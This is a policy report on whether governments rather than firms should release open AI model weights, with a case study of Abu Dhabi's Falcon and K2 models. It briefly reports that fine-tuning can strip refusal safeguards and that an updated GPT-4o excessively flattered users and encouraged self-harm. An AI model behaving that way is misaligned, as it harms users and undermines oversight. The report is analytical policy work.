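# When governments rather than firms decide whether to release frontier AI weights openly

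## What does it mean for a government to decide on releasing model weights?

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to a user's input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights online for anyone to download.

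Companies such as Meta, with its Llama models, and Alibaba, with Qwen, have made most decisions about whether to release model weights so far. Governments now make or shape a growing number of these decisions. They own laboratories, pay for training, buy from developers, hold shares in them and control exports. The United Arab Emirates, France, India and China have each become involved in a different way.

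### Open and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chatbot or a programming interface. A frontier model is among the most capable available at the time.

"Open source" is a looser label, and usually a wrong one. *AI openness*, a summary of OECD guidance for policymakers, describes openness as a spectrum because a developer can publish or withhold the code, documentation, data and weights separately. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

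A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 lets people use, change and redistribute a model commercially, while a restrictive one may require attribution or forbid commercial use. A government deciding on release therefore chooses among publishing the weights, publishing them under conditions, and withholding them. Licence conditions would not stop most people who want to use a model for crime, because they do not care about breaking a licence.

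### Why a release is permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to reverse the release. A developer can take down its own download page, but people who already have copies can keep and share them.

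The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A company that runs a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and ban accounts. It can't do any of this with a copy running on a private computer.

Releasing the weights also weakens a model's safeguards. Filters that screen questions and answers are separate programs, so a user with the weights can run the model without them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights, but further training (fine-tuning) can undo this, sometimes even when the person doing it has no harmful aim. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They see more promise in removing dangerous material before training begins. Filtering out whole areas of science has markedly reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks,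 although one attempt on gpt-oss had no useful effect. They still expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards laborious.

This permanence also benefits users. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists among the benefits of open weights that users can keep their data in-house and that no provider can change or retire the model they use. A ministry that depends on a model has reason to want both. But a government that publishes weights can reverse its decision only before release. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment for this reason. In a staged deployment, the developer first gives limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights later, if at all.

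### Marginal risk

Because a release cannot be reversed, much of the argument is about how much harm it would add. This added harm, called marginal risk, is the expected harm if the weights are public minus the expected harm if the developer withholds them and everyone still has search engines, closed services and existing open-weight models.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave an early framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond existing tools and closed models. They concluded that research at the time was too thin to establish this risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that some of the disagreement arose because earlier studies had examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November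 2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

Whether releasing a model's weights appears to add much risk can depend on the baseline used for comparison. The OECD reasons that release may add relatively little risk when closed commercial systems already offer the same capabilities widely. This seems right for uses those systems allow. The argument is weaker where the closed developer monitors and blocks dangerous uses, because an openly released model of equal ability then gives people something they could not get before.

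The OECD itself raises a further problem it calls the "boiling frog" effect. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so releases that each add little can together add a great deal. The OECD also notes that what counts as marginal may differ between countries, and advises governments to use the comparison only as part of a wider assessment. The comparison can also become outdated. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to show that testing a model on the day of release cannot rule out later harm, because other people's fine-tuning can further weaken its protections.

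### Five ways a state can hold the decision

A state-backed model is one that a government owns, funds or commissions, wholly or in large part. Backing alone does not show who chose to publish the weights. A useful test is whether the government's choice stands when the developer disagrees, because a government only influences the decision if the developer can refuse and accept the consequences.

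A government that owns an AI laboratory can order or forbid the release of its models' weights. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the Falcon models of the Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, among state-backed efforts. Some governments will leave the choice to their laboratories' managers while keeping the power to decide themselves.

**Conditions on funding.** South Korea's science ministry funds a programme of models trained from scratch. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a tracker from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes the programme as explicitly framed around open-source commercial use. Under it, a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom published A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence. A government decides on release through funding only if the contract requires publication,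 and it then decides before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. If the government only states a preference, the developer still makes the choice.

A government can influence a firm's decision on releasing weights by becoming its customer or shareholder. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that France and Germany have partnered with European firms such as Mistral AI and SAP on AI systems for public administration. A customer that large can bargain for terms, including a private copy of the weights, and a shareholder can press its view on the board. But without a majority or special voting rights, neither can compel a company to publish its weights or stop it from doing so.

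A government with licensing authority over a release can decide to block it, but cannot make an unwilling company publish. China's export rules let its authorities require permission before certain technologies leave the country. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule did not cover published weights, and in May the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

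In July 2023, seven American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which included releasing model weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. No law required this, so it counts as influence rather than a government decision. The distinction is less clear when a company needs the same government for contracts or export permissions, because an informal request may then be very hard to refuse, and outsiders may never learn who made the decision.

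A government can hold several of these roles at once, such as funder and licensing authority, and its ministries may want different things.

### What governments have released so far

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also keeps the fullest count of what happens to state-backed models. Its Sovereign AI Index, which covers government-backed projects outside the United States and China, listed 50 language-model projects in January 2026. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by index co-author Chavez (2026), classifies 43 of them as open or due to be released openly.

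| Release status, January 2026 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Weights public, permissive licence | 26 |
| Weights public, with restrictions | 11 |
| Announced as open, not yet released | 6 |
| Clearly closed | 3 |
| Unclear from public information | 4 |

The three closed projects were Brazil's SoberanIA (at its launch), Oman's Moein (which serves the government internally), and Viettel's administrative pilot in Vietnam.

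These figures show a strong tendency towards openness, but they do not show that 43 governments decided to publish. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets a threshold of $250,000 in public support for model projects with a disclosed budget, and that support can be a grant, an investment by a state-owned company or an allocation of computing time. A project can therefore qualify while its developer keeps full control of the release. The index also excludes contracts that mainly buy access to commercial AI, so it does not count a government that only subscribes to a closed model. More than half of the projects that disclose how they were made adapt an existing open-weight model, known as a base model, and generally pass on its licence, so their openness comes partly from the base model.

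CNAS's updated count, *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (August 2026), lists 184 projects in 67 countries, up from 139 in 56 jurisdictions. The updated tracker includes about 63 model projects. CNAS did not publish a new breakdown by release status, so the January breakdown remains the latest.

Most of these models are well below the frontier, including, according to CNAS, every model on its list that a country trained from scratch. About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. A weaker model can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, Switzerland's national model, to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned model did better than Meta's Llama Scout.

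The count is limited evidence because the models it covers have low capability. A government that publishes a modest language model gives up little and adds little risk, so its choice is weak evidence of what it would do with a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The strongest open-weight models come from private companies, mostly Chinese ones, and states influence those releases mainly through licences, vetoes and requests.

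### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models in general capabilities on 3 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on a broad index of capabilities as that open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

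In cybersecurity, the published figure is roughly twice as large. Writing for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry and Jaeho Lee found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

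Much of the difference comes from whether the estimate covers cyber or general capabilities. On its general index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, well below its cyber figure. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, points the same way for a single model. Kimi matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks built for testing attacks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months, compared with 64 days on Raschka's general measure.

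Timing accounts for some of the rest. Epoch AI published its cyber estimate on 16 October, before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November. Any such figure also changes over time. Raschka's rose from 64 days to 93 within a month only because no better open-weight model appeared.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, towards questions they can see. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true gap longer than any of these estimates.

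The cyber figure is more relevant for judging misuse. AISI treats that gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In July it estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and in December it judged that the gap was broadly unchanged.

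## Why would a government publish weights that a firm would keep?

A company that publishes a model's weights lets its customers run the model without paying for it, and gives its rivals the same files. A government seldom sells access to its models, so it gives up much less revenue. It may also want benefits that a company's accounts don't include, such as software that works well in the national language, or goodwill in countries that adopt its model. Neither companies nor governments have much reason to count harm to people in other countries.

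### What a firm weighs

Lost service revenue is the most obvious cost of publishing weights, and Alibaba changed course over it within a year. It published most of its Qwen models but sold access to the largest ones, the Max series. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026. Engineers wanted to publish all the weights, but managers cared more about service revenue and prevailed at first. According to the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, Alibaba put a business veteran in charge of its AI division as part of a move towards models it could make money from. The newsletter AI Central reported that the company would keep its most capable versions for paying customers.

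Then in August Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Yicai Global, in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, attributes the change to the market share that other Chinese firms had won with cheap open models. Alibaba was giving away a strong product, which entered one web programming leaderboard in fourth place, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

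A firm can recover some of this revenue by selling something else. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run its open Qwen models on their own machines still need cloud computing for their finished products. The chipmaker Nvidia published a model designed to run on its chips. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford HAI study of Chinese open-weight developers, considers it uncertain whether such strategies will pay in the long run.

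Reputation matters most to companies that few people know or trust. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that the release of DeepSeek-R1 changed the leadership's mind. They saw that a company could become famous by publishing weights and still earn money from its paid service. Li also gave trust as a reason, saying that Americans "just don't accept your API" (the interface through which a company sells access) when the company is Chinese, so Zhipu had to publish its weights to reach them. Li was promoting the company, but the explanation fits what Zhipu did.

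Publishing weights can also help a young company recruit. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) argues that widely downloaded models helped newcomers such as Moonshot and MiniMax attract engineers, capital and customers. MiniMax's share price doubled on its first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, though investors may have had other reasons for buying.

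Liability is a reason to keep a model closed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), a paper on AI strategy for medium-sized countries, points out that an open developer is an easier target for copyright claims because outsiders can see more of what it did. It gives the example of Stability AI, which Getty Images and several artists sued after the company released image models trained on public data. A government may face similar claims, but a lawsuit is less likely to bankrupt it.

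A firm may also publish weights to lower a rival's prices. Once the weights are public, any hosting company can offer the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Luong compares two models with the same score on a broad capability index in January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. This doesn't show that Moonshot published its weights to hurt OpenAI, and Luong attributes the low prices partly to Chinese customers being less willing to pay for software.

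Publishing also helps rivals directly. Luong cites reports that Meta planned to keep its next flagship closed partly because Chinese laboratories had used Llama to speed up their own work.

### What a state weighs

Many reasons for a government to build a model, most clearly independence from foreign suppliers, are not reasons to publish it. CNAS finds that more countries are training models from scratch because they fear losing access to foreign ones. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) quotes Australia's national science agency on the risk that foreign models become "too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed". But a government that holds the weights of its own model is safe from these risks even if nobody else has a copy.

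Publication extends that security to people outside the government. A hospital or a small firm with its own copy doesn't depend on a foreign supplier, or on the ministry continuing to fund a service. Outsiders can also inspect the model. Portugal published the weights, data and code of Amália, its national model, which it intends to use in public services and naval decision-making. The Next Web's article *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model* calls publication the surest way to keep the option of auditing the model. Portugal's own auditors could have examined an unpublished model, so publication mainly helps independent researchers and the public.

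National languages give a government a better reason to publish. A firm earns little from a language with few paying customers, but a government may want as many people as possible to use it. According to Chavez, Singapore budgeted about $52 million for SEA-LION, a family of open models for eleven South-East Asian languages. Free weights make such a model cheaper to adopt, so the language spreads further.

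Culture is part of the same motive. When Taiwan's national academy tested a language model in 2023, the model gave China's date for National Day instead of Taiwan's. Training data from China probably contributed to the mistake.

Some governments also want to influence what AI systems tell their citizens. Fulcrum, a website on South-East Asian affairs, describes this as a main reason for building national models. Publishing the weights works against that aim, because anyone can retrain an open model to give different answers.

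The economic case for publishing is that a government can collect gains that a firm can't. A firm earns money from a published model only if it sells something alongside it, while a government can tax every business that uses the model and also benefits from the jobs. The Tony Blair Institute argues that governments should support openness because most of AI's value will come from using and adapting models. It also warns against building national models from scratch, since these would fall behind the frontier within months. Together, these arguments favour using open weights more than publishing new ones, because a country can get much of the economic benefit by downloading a model that someone else paid for.

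The Tony Blair Institute's paper is stronger on benefits than on risks. It cites an estimate that the average country's GDP would be 2.2 per cent lower in the long run if nobody contributed to open-source software, and it cites the military's wide use of such software as evidence that openness can be secure. But both facts concern software that engineers can read line by line, and the paper concedes that they cannot read a model that way.

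Some of the people involved in the paper also had an interest in its conclusions. Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, wrote the foreword and praised the recommendations for supporting the path Ukraine was already on, which includes building its national model on Google's open-weight Gemma. In the acknowledgements, the institute thanks employees of Meta, Scale AI and Red Hat, though it notes that they do not necessarily endorse the paper.

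Prestige is harder to measure. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) questions whether the national model from Egune AI, a Mongolian company with about 20,000 daily users and no profits yet, will ever be more than a symbol of pride. It predicts that the main winners from such projects will be foreign chipmakers, above all Nvidia. A government can also gain prestige without publishing weights. Oman unveiled its national model, Mu'een, at a large technology exhibition in September 2025 and kept it for government use.

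### Influence abroad and technical standards

Gaining influence abroad is the motive that most requires a government to publish weights, because foreigners have to be able to use the model. Spain wants its models to strengthen ties with Latin America, according to Chavez, and the UAE set up a $300 million foundation to support open AI and the use of its Falcon models worldwide. Chavez adds that building a model may earn a country a seat in international negotiations over AI rules.

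In July 2026, 29 countries joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization as founding members. Cheung and Wang compare it to the development bank Beijing founded a decade earlier, with access to models in place of loans. They quote the Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin, who calls the approach "using technology to carry rules". Zhang expects countries that accept free models to naturally accept the technical standards and norms that come with them, and he thinks this will work better than exporting the rules alone.

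The Tony Blair Institute describes two ways this could happen. A country might adopt the chips and cloud services sold with a model, or its companies might build so many applications around one family of models that switching becomes expensive. As an example of the first, Huawei has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa.

American officials reason similarly. The US government's 2025 AI action plan treats open models as a way to spread American technology. According to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), the rationale for a federal programme to export American AI is that building other countries' AI infrastructure will help the United States shape global standards.

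Chinese models have spread. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that other developers had built more than 300,000 models from Qwen. But downloads do not show that anyone has accepted Chinese rules. Luong cites a RAND estimate that American services received 93 per cent of worldwide visits to language-model websites in August 2025, and suggests that business customers may prefer American models for political and security reasons.

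Singapore's experience is further evidence against lock-in. Its SEA-LION team trained the first version from scratch, built the second on Meta's Llama and the third on Google's Gemma, and Singapore's national AI programme has since used Qwen. A team that can change suppliers this often is not tied to one country's standards. Lock-in seems more likely where a government also buys the exporter's chips and cloud services, or lacks the engineers to switch models.

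Luong takes the danger more seriously, warning that Chinese models could become the foundation of AI development worldwide. The commission that published the paper advises Congress on the security effects of economic ties with China, so its staff have reason to look for such threats. Still, Luong reports the evidence against the argument and does not settle whether China chose openness as a strategy or because it is short of computing power.

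### A worked illustration

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these motives can lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose that publishing it would add expected harm of 200 worldwide. Each decision-maker releases the model if its own benefit, net of costs such as lost revenue, is larger than the part of that harm it would bear.

| Decider | Net benefit | Share of harm | Harm it bears | Decision |
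|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | −3 | 0.5% | 1 | Withholds |
| Small state | 10 | 1% | 2 | Releases |
| Large state | 10 | 18% | 36 | Withholds |

The firm withholds the weights because it would lose 3 by publishing them, even if the model were harmless. If rivals' success turned that loss into a gain of 3, as a similar change in the market may have done for Alibaba, the firm would publish, because it bears only 1 of the 200 in harm. The small state publishes because 99 per cent of the harm falls on other countries. The large state has the same benefit but bears more of the harm itself.

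Each state would stop publishing when the expected harm reached its benefit divided by its share of the harm. For the small state this is 10 ÷ 0.01, or 1,000, and for the large state it is 10 ÷ 0.18, or about 56. As models become more capable and the expected harm rises, the large state would therefore stop long before the small one. A firm with a benefit of 3 would keep publishing until the harm reached 600.

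This prediction depends on both states gaining the same amount. Some benefits, such as those to domestic industry, grow with the size of the country. If the large state's benefit were also eighteen times as large, it would be 180, far more than the 36 it bears, and both states would stop at the same point. So size should matter most when a government publishes for prestige or influence, which a small country may gain as easily as a large one.

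China doesn't fit the simple prediction well. It has roughly a sixth of the world's people, yet its government has supported the companies that publish the strongest open weights. Its leaders may expect a larger benefit than the illustration allows, or less harm. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publication changes little for China's security, because few people have the computing power to use the largest models at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. This may be too optimistic, since Zhipu publishes such models and a criminal can rent computing power.

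The illustration also leaves out the benefit to people abroad. If foreign users gained 300 from the model, publishing it would make the world better off, even though the large state would withhold it.

It also treats the expected harm as known. A government's security agencies may have secret information that companies rarely have about who is planning attacks or which power stations are vulnerable, and this could raise or lower the estimate.

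Elections affect when governments release models because a minister can announce one before a vote, while any harm may appear years later under a successor. Prestige makes this worse. The most capable model usually earns the most attention, so the political benefit of releasing a model grows with the danger.

Harm from a release also isn't proportional to a country's population. A model that is good at breaking into banking systems threatens a country whose economy runs online more than one that still relies on cash. A poor country with few security engineers might suffer far more than its share of the harm. A government might even accept a release because it expects most of the damage to fall on a rival.

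### States that withhold

CNAS lists three state-backed models as closed, those of Brazil, Oman and Vietnam. At least two of them began as tools for officials. The first phase of Oman's Mu'een was for 20,000 government employees, according to the Oman Observer's *First large language model Mu’een launched* (2025). In Vietnam, the information ministry assigned the state-owned company Viettel to develop and test a language model and an assistant for its civil servants, according to Báo Hải Dương's *Research and test the development of virtual assistants for officials* (2023).

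Publishing a tool like this has little benefit for its owner. It can also be risky if the tool was trained on internal documents, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. People's Army Newspaper reports that Viettel trained a later model partly on administrative data and real conversations. The risk of exposing such data would be a sensible reason to keep a model closed, though it is unrelated to the fear that criminals might use the model. Brazil may still publish SoberanIA later.

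These cases weaken the contrast between firms and states. Zhipu published its weights because it needed foreigners to trust it, while Oman did not need foreign users. The owner's purpose for the model may predict the decision better than whether the owner is a government.

### Would a government be more careful than a firm?

The best case for letting the government decide starts with its responsibility for dealing with the harm a model causes. If criminals use a published model to shut down hospitals, the government has to restore the hospitals, pay for the police investigation and answer to voters, while the firm that published it may lose a lawsuit and some customers. A government can also ask its intelligence agencies how much a model would help people they already watch, and it has less need to match a competitor's release within weeks. Some Chinese scholars want the state to use its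 authority to restrict releases. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li to forbid publishing any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems.

Firms can also be careful, and Meta is the best example. When it tested its Muse Spark model for dangerous abilities, it found that the model's chemical and biological abilities, before safeguards, crossed the company's "high risk" threshold. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, as saying that the model in its current form was "not suitable for open sourcing". Meta instead offered it through its own service, where it judged the remaining risk acceptable, according to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. No government forced this choice, but Meta also had commercial reasons to stop publishing its best models, so the decision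 doesn't show whether it would withhold a model if doing so lost it money.

A government's security interests can also favour publication. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing sees open weights as good for national security because Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces can run the models without a supplier who might cut them off. Private companies make those models, so a policy of openness gives the state the weights without a separate deal for each one. Security agencies are also responsible for protecting their own country, and may care little if the weights are used to attack another.

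A government is likely to be more careful than a firm about releasing weights when its security agencies take part in the decision and much of the harm from a release would fall on its own country. But a small state seeking prestige could easily be less careful than a company with a profitable service to protect.

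## How does the United Arab Emirates release models it owns?

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a government that owns the models it releases. The emirate of Abu Dhabi owns the laboratory that builds Falcon, and has a state university that builds a second family of models, K2. Falcon came close to the frontier in 2023 but has since become a line of small models under a custom licence. K2 models have become larger, and their licence terms less restrictive.

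### Who can approve a release

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which builds Falcon, is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), a government body. The law that created ATRC, printed in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020), places it under the Executive Council, which governs the emirate. The Executive Council's chairman appoints ATRC's board and secretary-general. ATRC must submit its plans and budget for approval and report every three months. The law also makes ATRC responsible for carrying out strategy on the intellectual property from its research, which presumably includes model weights.

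Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both the Executive Council and ATRC's board, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed issues resolution to restructure Advanced Technology Research*. He therefore leads both the body that runs the laboratory and the one that supervises it.

Another council sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. According to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi reconstitutes AI policy council*, its members include Faisal Al Bannai, the secretary-general of ATRC; Peng Xiao, who runs the technology company G42; and the chair of the state AI university's board. They could agree on a release in one meeting, but whether they discuss releases is not public.

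The 2020 law sets no procedure for publishing a model. When TII published Falcon 40B, Al Bannai and TII's chief executive, Ray Johnson, announced it. In its statement, the Abu Dhabi Media Office did not name anyone who had approved the release or mention any testing for misuse. Al Bannai's part in the announcement suggests that ATRC at least agreed to the release. The Executive Council might vote on each release, leave the decision to ATRC, or learn of releases only afterward, through a quarterly report.

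### Falcon's releases since 2023

TII unveiled Falcon 40B in March 2023 and published its weights in May. The government announced that it was open source for research and commercial use, but the first licence (TII, 2023) required anyone who expected revenue from Falcon to apply for permission and pay royalties. The licence also counted a model trained on Falcon's answers as derived from Falcon.

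TII waived the royalties that summer and moved the model to the Apache 2.0 license. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* reports that TII also began talking then about a worldwide community of Falcon developers. Royalties would have discouraged those developers, and a laboratory with government funding could afford to forgo the income. *Falcon Ascends*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Falcon overtook Meta's LLaMA at the top of a ranking of open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them.

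Falcon 180B, published in September 2023, came closest to the frontier. Its developers, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), wrote in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* that to their knowledge it was one of the three best language models in the world, along with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large, though they put it slightly behind Google's model. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2023) described the licence as based on Apache 2.0. TII did start from the Apache text, but it added limits on use and hosting.

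| Model | Published | Largest version | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 40 billion parameters | Royalties at first, then Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | Custom, limits use and hosting |
| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11 billion | Custom, limits use |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 10 billion | Custom, limits use |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 34 billion | Custom, limits use |

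TII has published much smaller models since 2023. The European Open Source AI Index's *Falcon* entry, an independent rating of Falcon-H1, confirms that anyone can download the weights. But its reviewers found no training code and only a small sample of the training data, and they judged that the licence was not open.

TII released Falcon H1R, which has 7 billion parameters, in January 2026. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R* reports that it scored 88.1 per cent on a 2024 school mathematics competition and did better than larger models from Microsoft, Alibaba and Nvidia. In October TII released Falcon-Emirati, a model of the same size for the Emirati dialect, according to the newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters as either model.

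The H1R result is good for such a small model, but it doesn't put TII back at the frontier. TII last had to decide whether to openly release a near-frontier model in 2023, when even the best models could do far less harm than today's.

### What the Falcon licence forbids

The custom licence gives everyone a permanent and irrevocable right to copy, change and redistribute the model, but restricts what they may do with it. TII (2024) used nearly the same clauses in its licences for Falcon 2 and a smaller model, Falcon Mamba, and in the general licence it introduced in December 2024.

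The most important clause requires users to follow a separate policy at all times. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) prohibits four things:

- breaking any applicable law
- exploiting or harming minors or other living beings
- producing or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others
- defaming, disparaging or harassing others

The policy doesn't mention weapons or hacking, although its ban on breaking the law covers most such uses. Read literally, the ban on disparaging others would prohibit using Falcon to write a harsh restaurant review. Another clause forbids using the model or its output to create anything for a purpose that conflicts with the policy.

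TII can change this policy at any time, and users are supposed to check its website for updates. Under Apache 2.0, a developer cannot add prohibitions after people have downloaded a model. Hakim Hacid, TII's chief researcher, said in Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI* that the institute keeps the right to change the terms if safety concerns arise. A bank using Falcon might obey a new rule, but the rule would not change how its copy of the model works.

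Anyone who distributes the model must hold recipients to the same restrictions. Anyone who makes a public statement about a model built on Falcon must include a prescribed sentence crediting TII, which publicizes the institute but does nothing for safety.

Falcon 180B's licence also restricted hosting. Under TII's terms (2023), a company could run the model for itself and sell products built on it, but needed permission to sell shared access through an API. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a cloud company could still rent machines to customers who ran their own copies. Two months after the release, ATRC launched AI71, a company that sells services built on Falcon. TII may have meant the clause to protect that business from cheaper hosts. It left the clause out of the Falcon 2 licence.

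### Could TII enforce the licence?

TII would have its best chance of enforcing the licence against a well-known company. If a cloud provider had sold access to Falcon 180B without permission, TII could easily have identified the provider and sued it for breach of the licence or of copyright.

Even that case would have been awkward. The licence does not specify which country's law applies or which court should hear a dispute. It calls the copyright permission irrevocable and has no clause ending it for misuse. It withdraws the patent permission from users who sue over patents but states no penalty for breaking the acceptable use policy. Falcon 180B's licence also cites the wrong section when it requires people who redistribute the model to pass on the hosting limits. It cites section 8, which covers trademarks, instead of section 9. A defendant's lawyer would raise this mistake, though a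 judge might overlook it.

TII has much more control over its Falcon mobile app. Under the app's terms, UAE law applies, UAE courts have jurisdiction, and TII can suspend an account. Hacid told Rest of World that TII is building tools to observe how people use Falcon and prevent misuse. These tools could work only in the app or another service TII runs.

### K2 Think and its Chinese base model

The K2 models come from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state university in Abu Dhabi. In September 2025 it released K2 Think with G42. *K2-Think* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning system built on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained Qwen2.5 further on long chains of reasoning and added techniques that use extra computing power when the model answers a question. They reported that it matched or beat much larger models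 on difficult mathematics, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. Their public website ran the model on chips from Cerebras, an American company.

The timing of K2 Think was awkward because the UAE was promoting a national model built on a Chinese one while it sought more American chips. In May 2025, G42 and several American firms, including OpenAI and Nvidia, had announced Stargate UAE, a very large data centre project in Abu Dhabi. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* notes that K2 Think followed only months later.

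Although K2 Think was built on Qwen, Alibaba had no veto over it because Alibaba had already published Qwen's weights. If Alibaba had stopped publishing its models, MBZUAI would have had to build later versions on an ageing base or find another supplier. MBZUAI also inherited any flaws in Qwen without being able to inspect all of Alibaba's training data.

MBZUAI solved this problem within five months with K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model released in January 2026 that uses a base model trained by the university's own institute. MBZUAI (2026) called the system "fully sovereign" in its press release, although Cerebras helped announce it.

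In September 2026 the university went further by releasing K2 Horizon, six models under the Apache 2.0 license. The smallest can run on a watch and the largest has 375 billion parameters. In its launch statement, MBZUAI (2026) promised weights, code, training data and methods for every model. But in the largest model's card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the university said the data and training code were still to come. On the university's own tests, this model matched or beat open-weight models up to 2.6 times its size at tasks such as using software tools.

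Abu Dhabi doesn't seem to have a single licensing policy. TII puts conditions on models small enough to run on a laptop, while MBZUAI publishes a far larger one with no acceptable use policy. Most likely, each institution chooses its own terms, though the government could overrule either.

### What American chips allow Washington to do

By training its own base model, MBZUAI ended its dependence on Alibaba but not on American hardware. Falcon also depends on American hardware. Amazon said in a 2025 press release that the Falcon models were trained on its cloud infrastructure. The US government could delay the UAE's next model, or make it more expensive to run, by restricting chips or cloud services.

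In July 2026, the United States began allowing the UAE government and approved companies, including G42, to obtain advanced chips without an export licence, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States, and its US investments of over $1 trillion.

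The department made a smaller concession to the state-backed investment firm MGX, promising to review its applications favourably, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and asked for the commerce secretary to testify about national security risks. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family.

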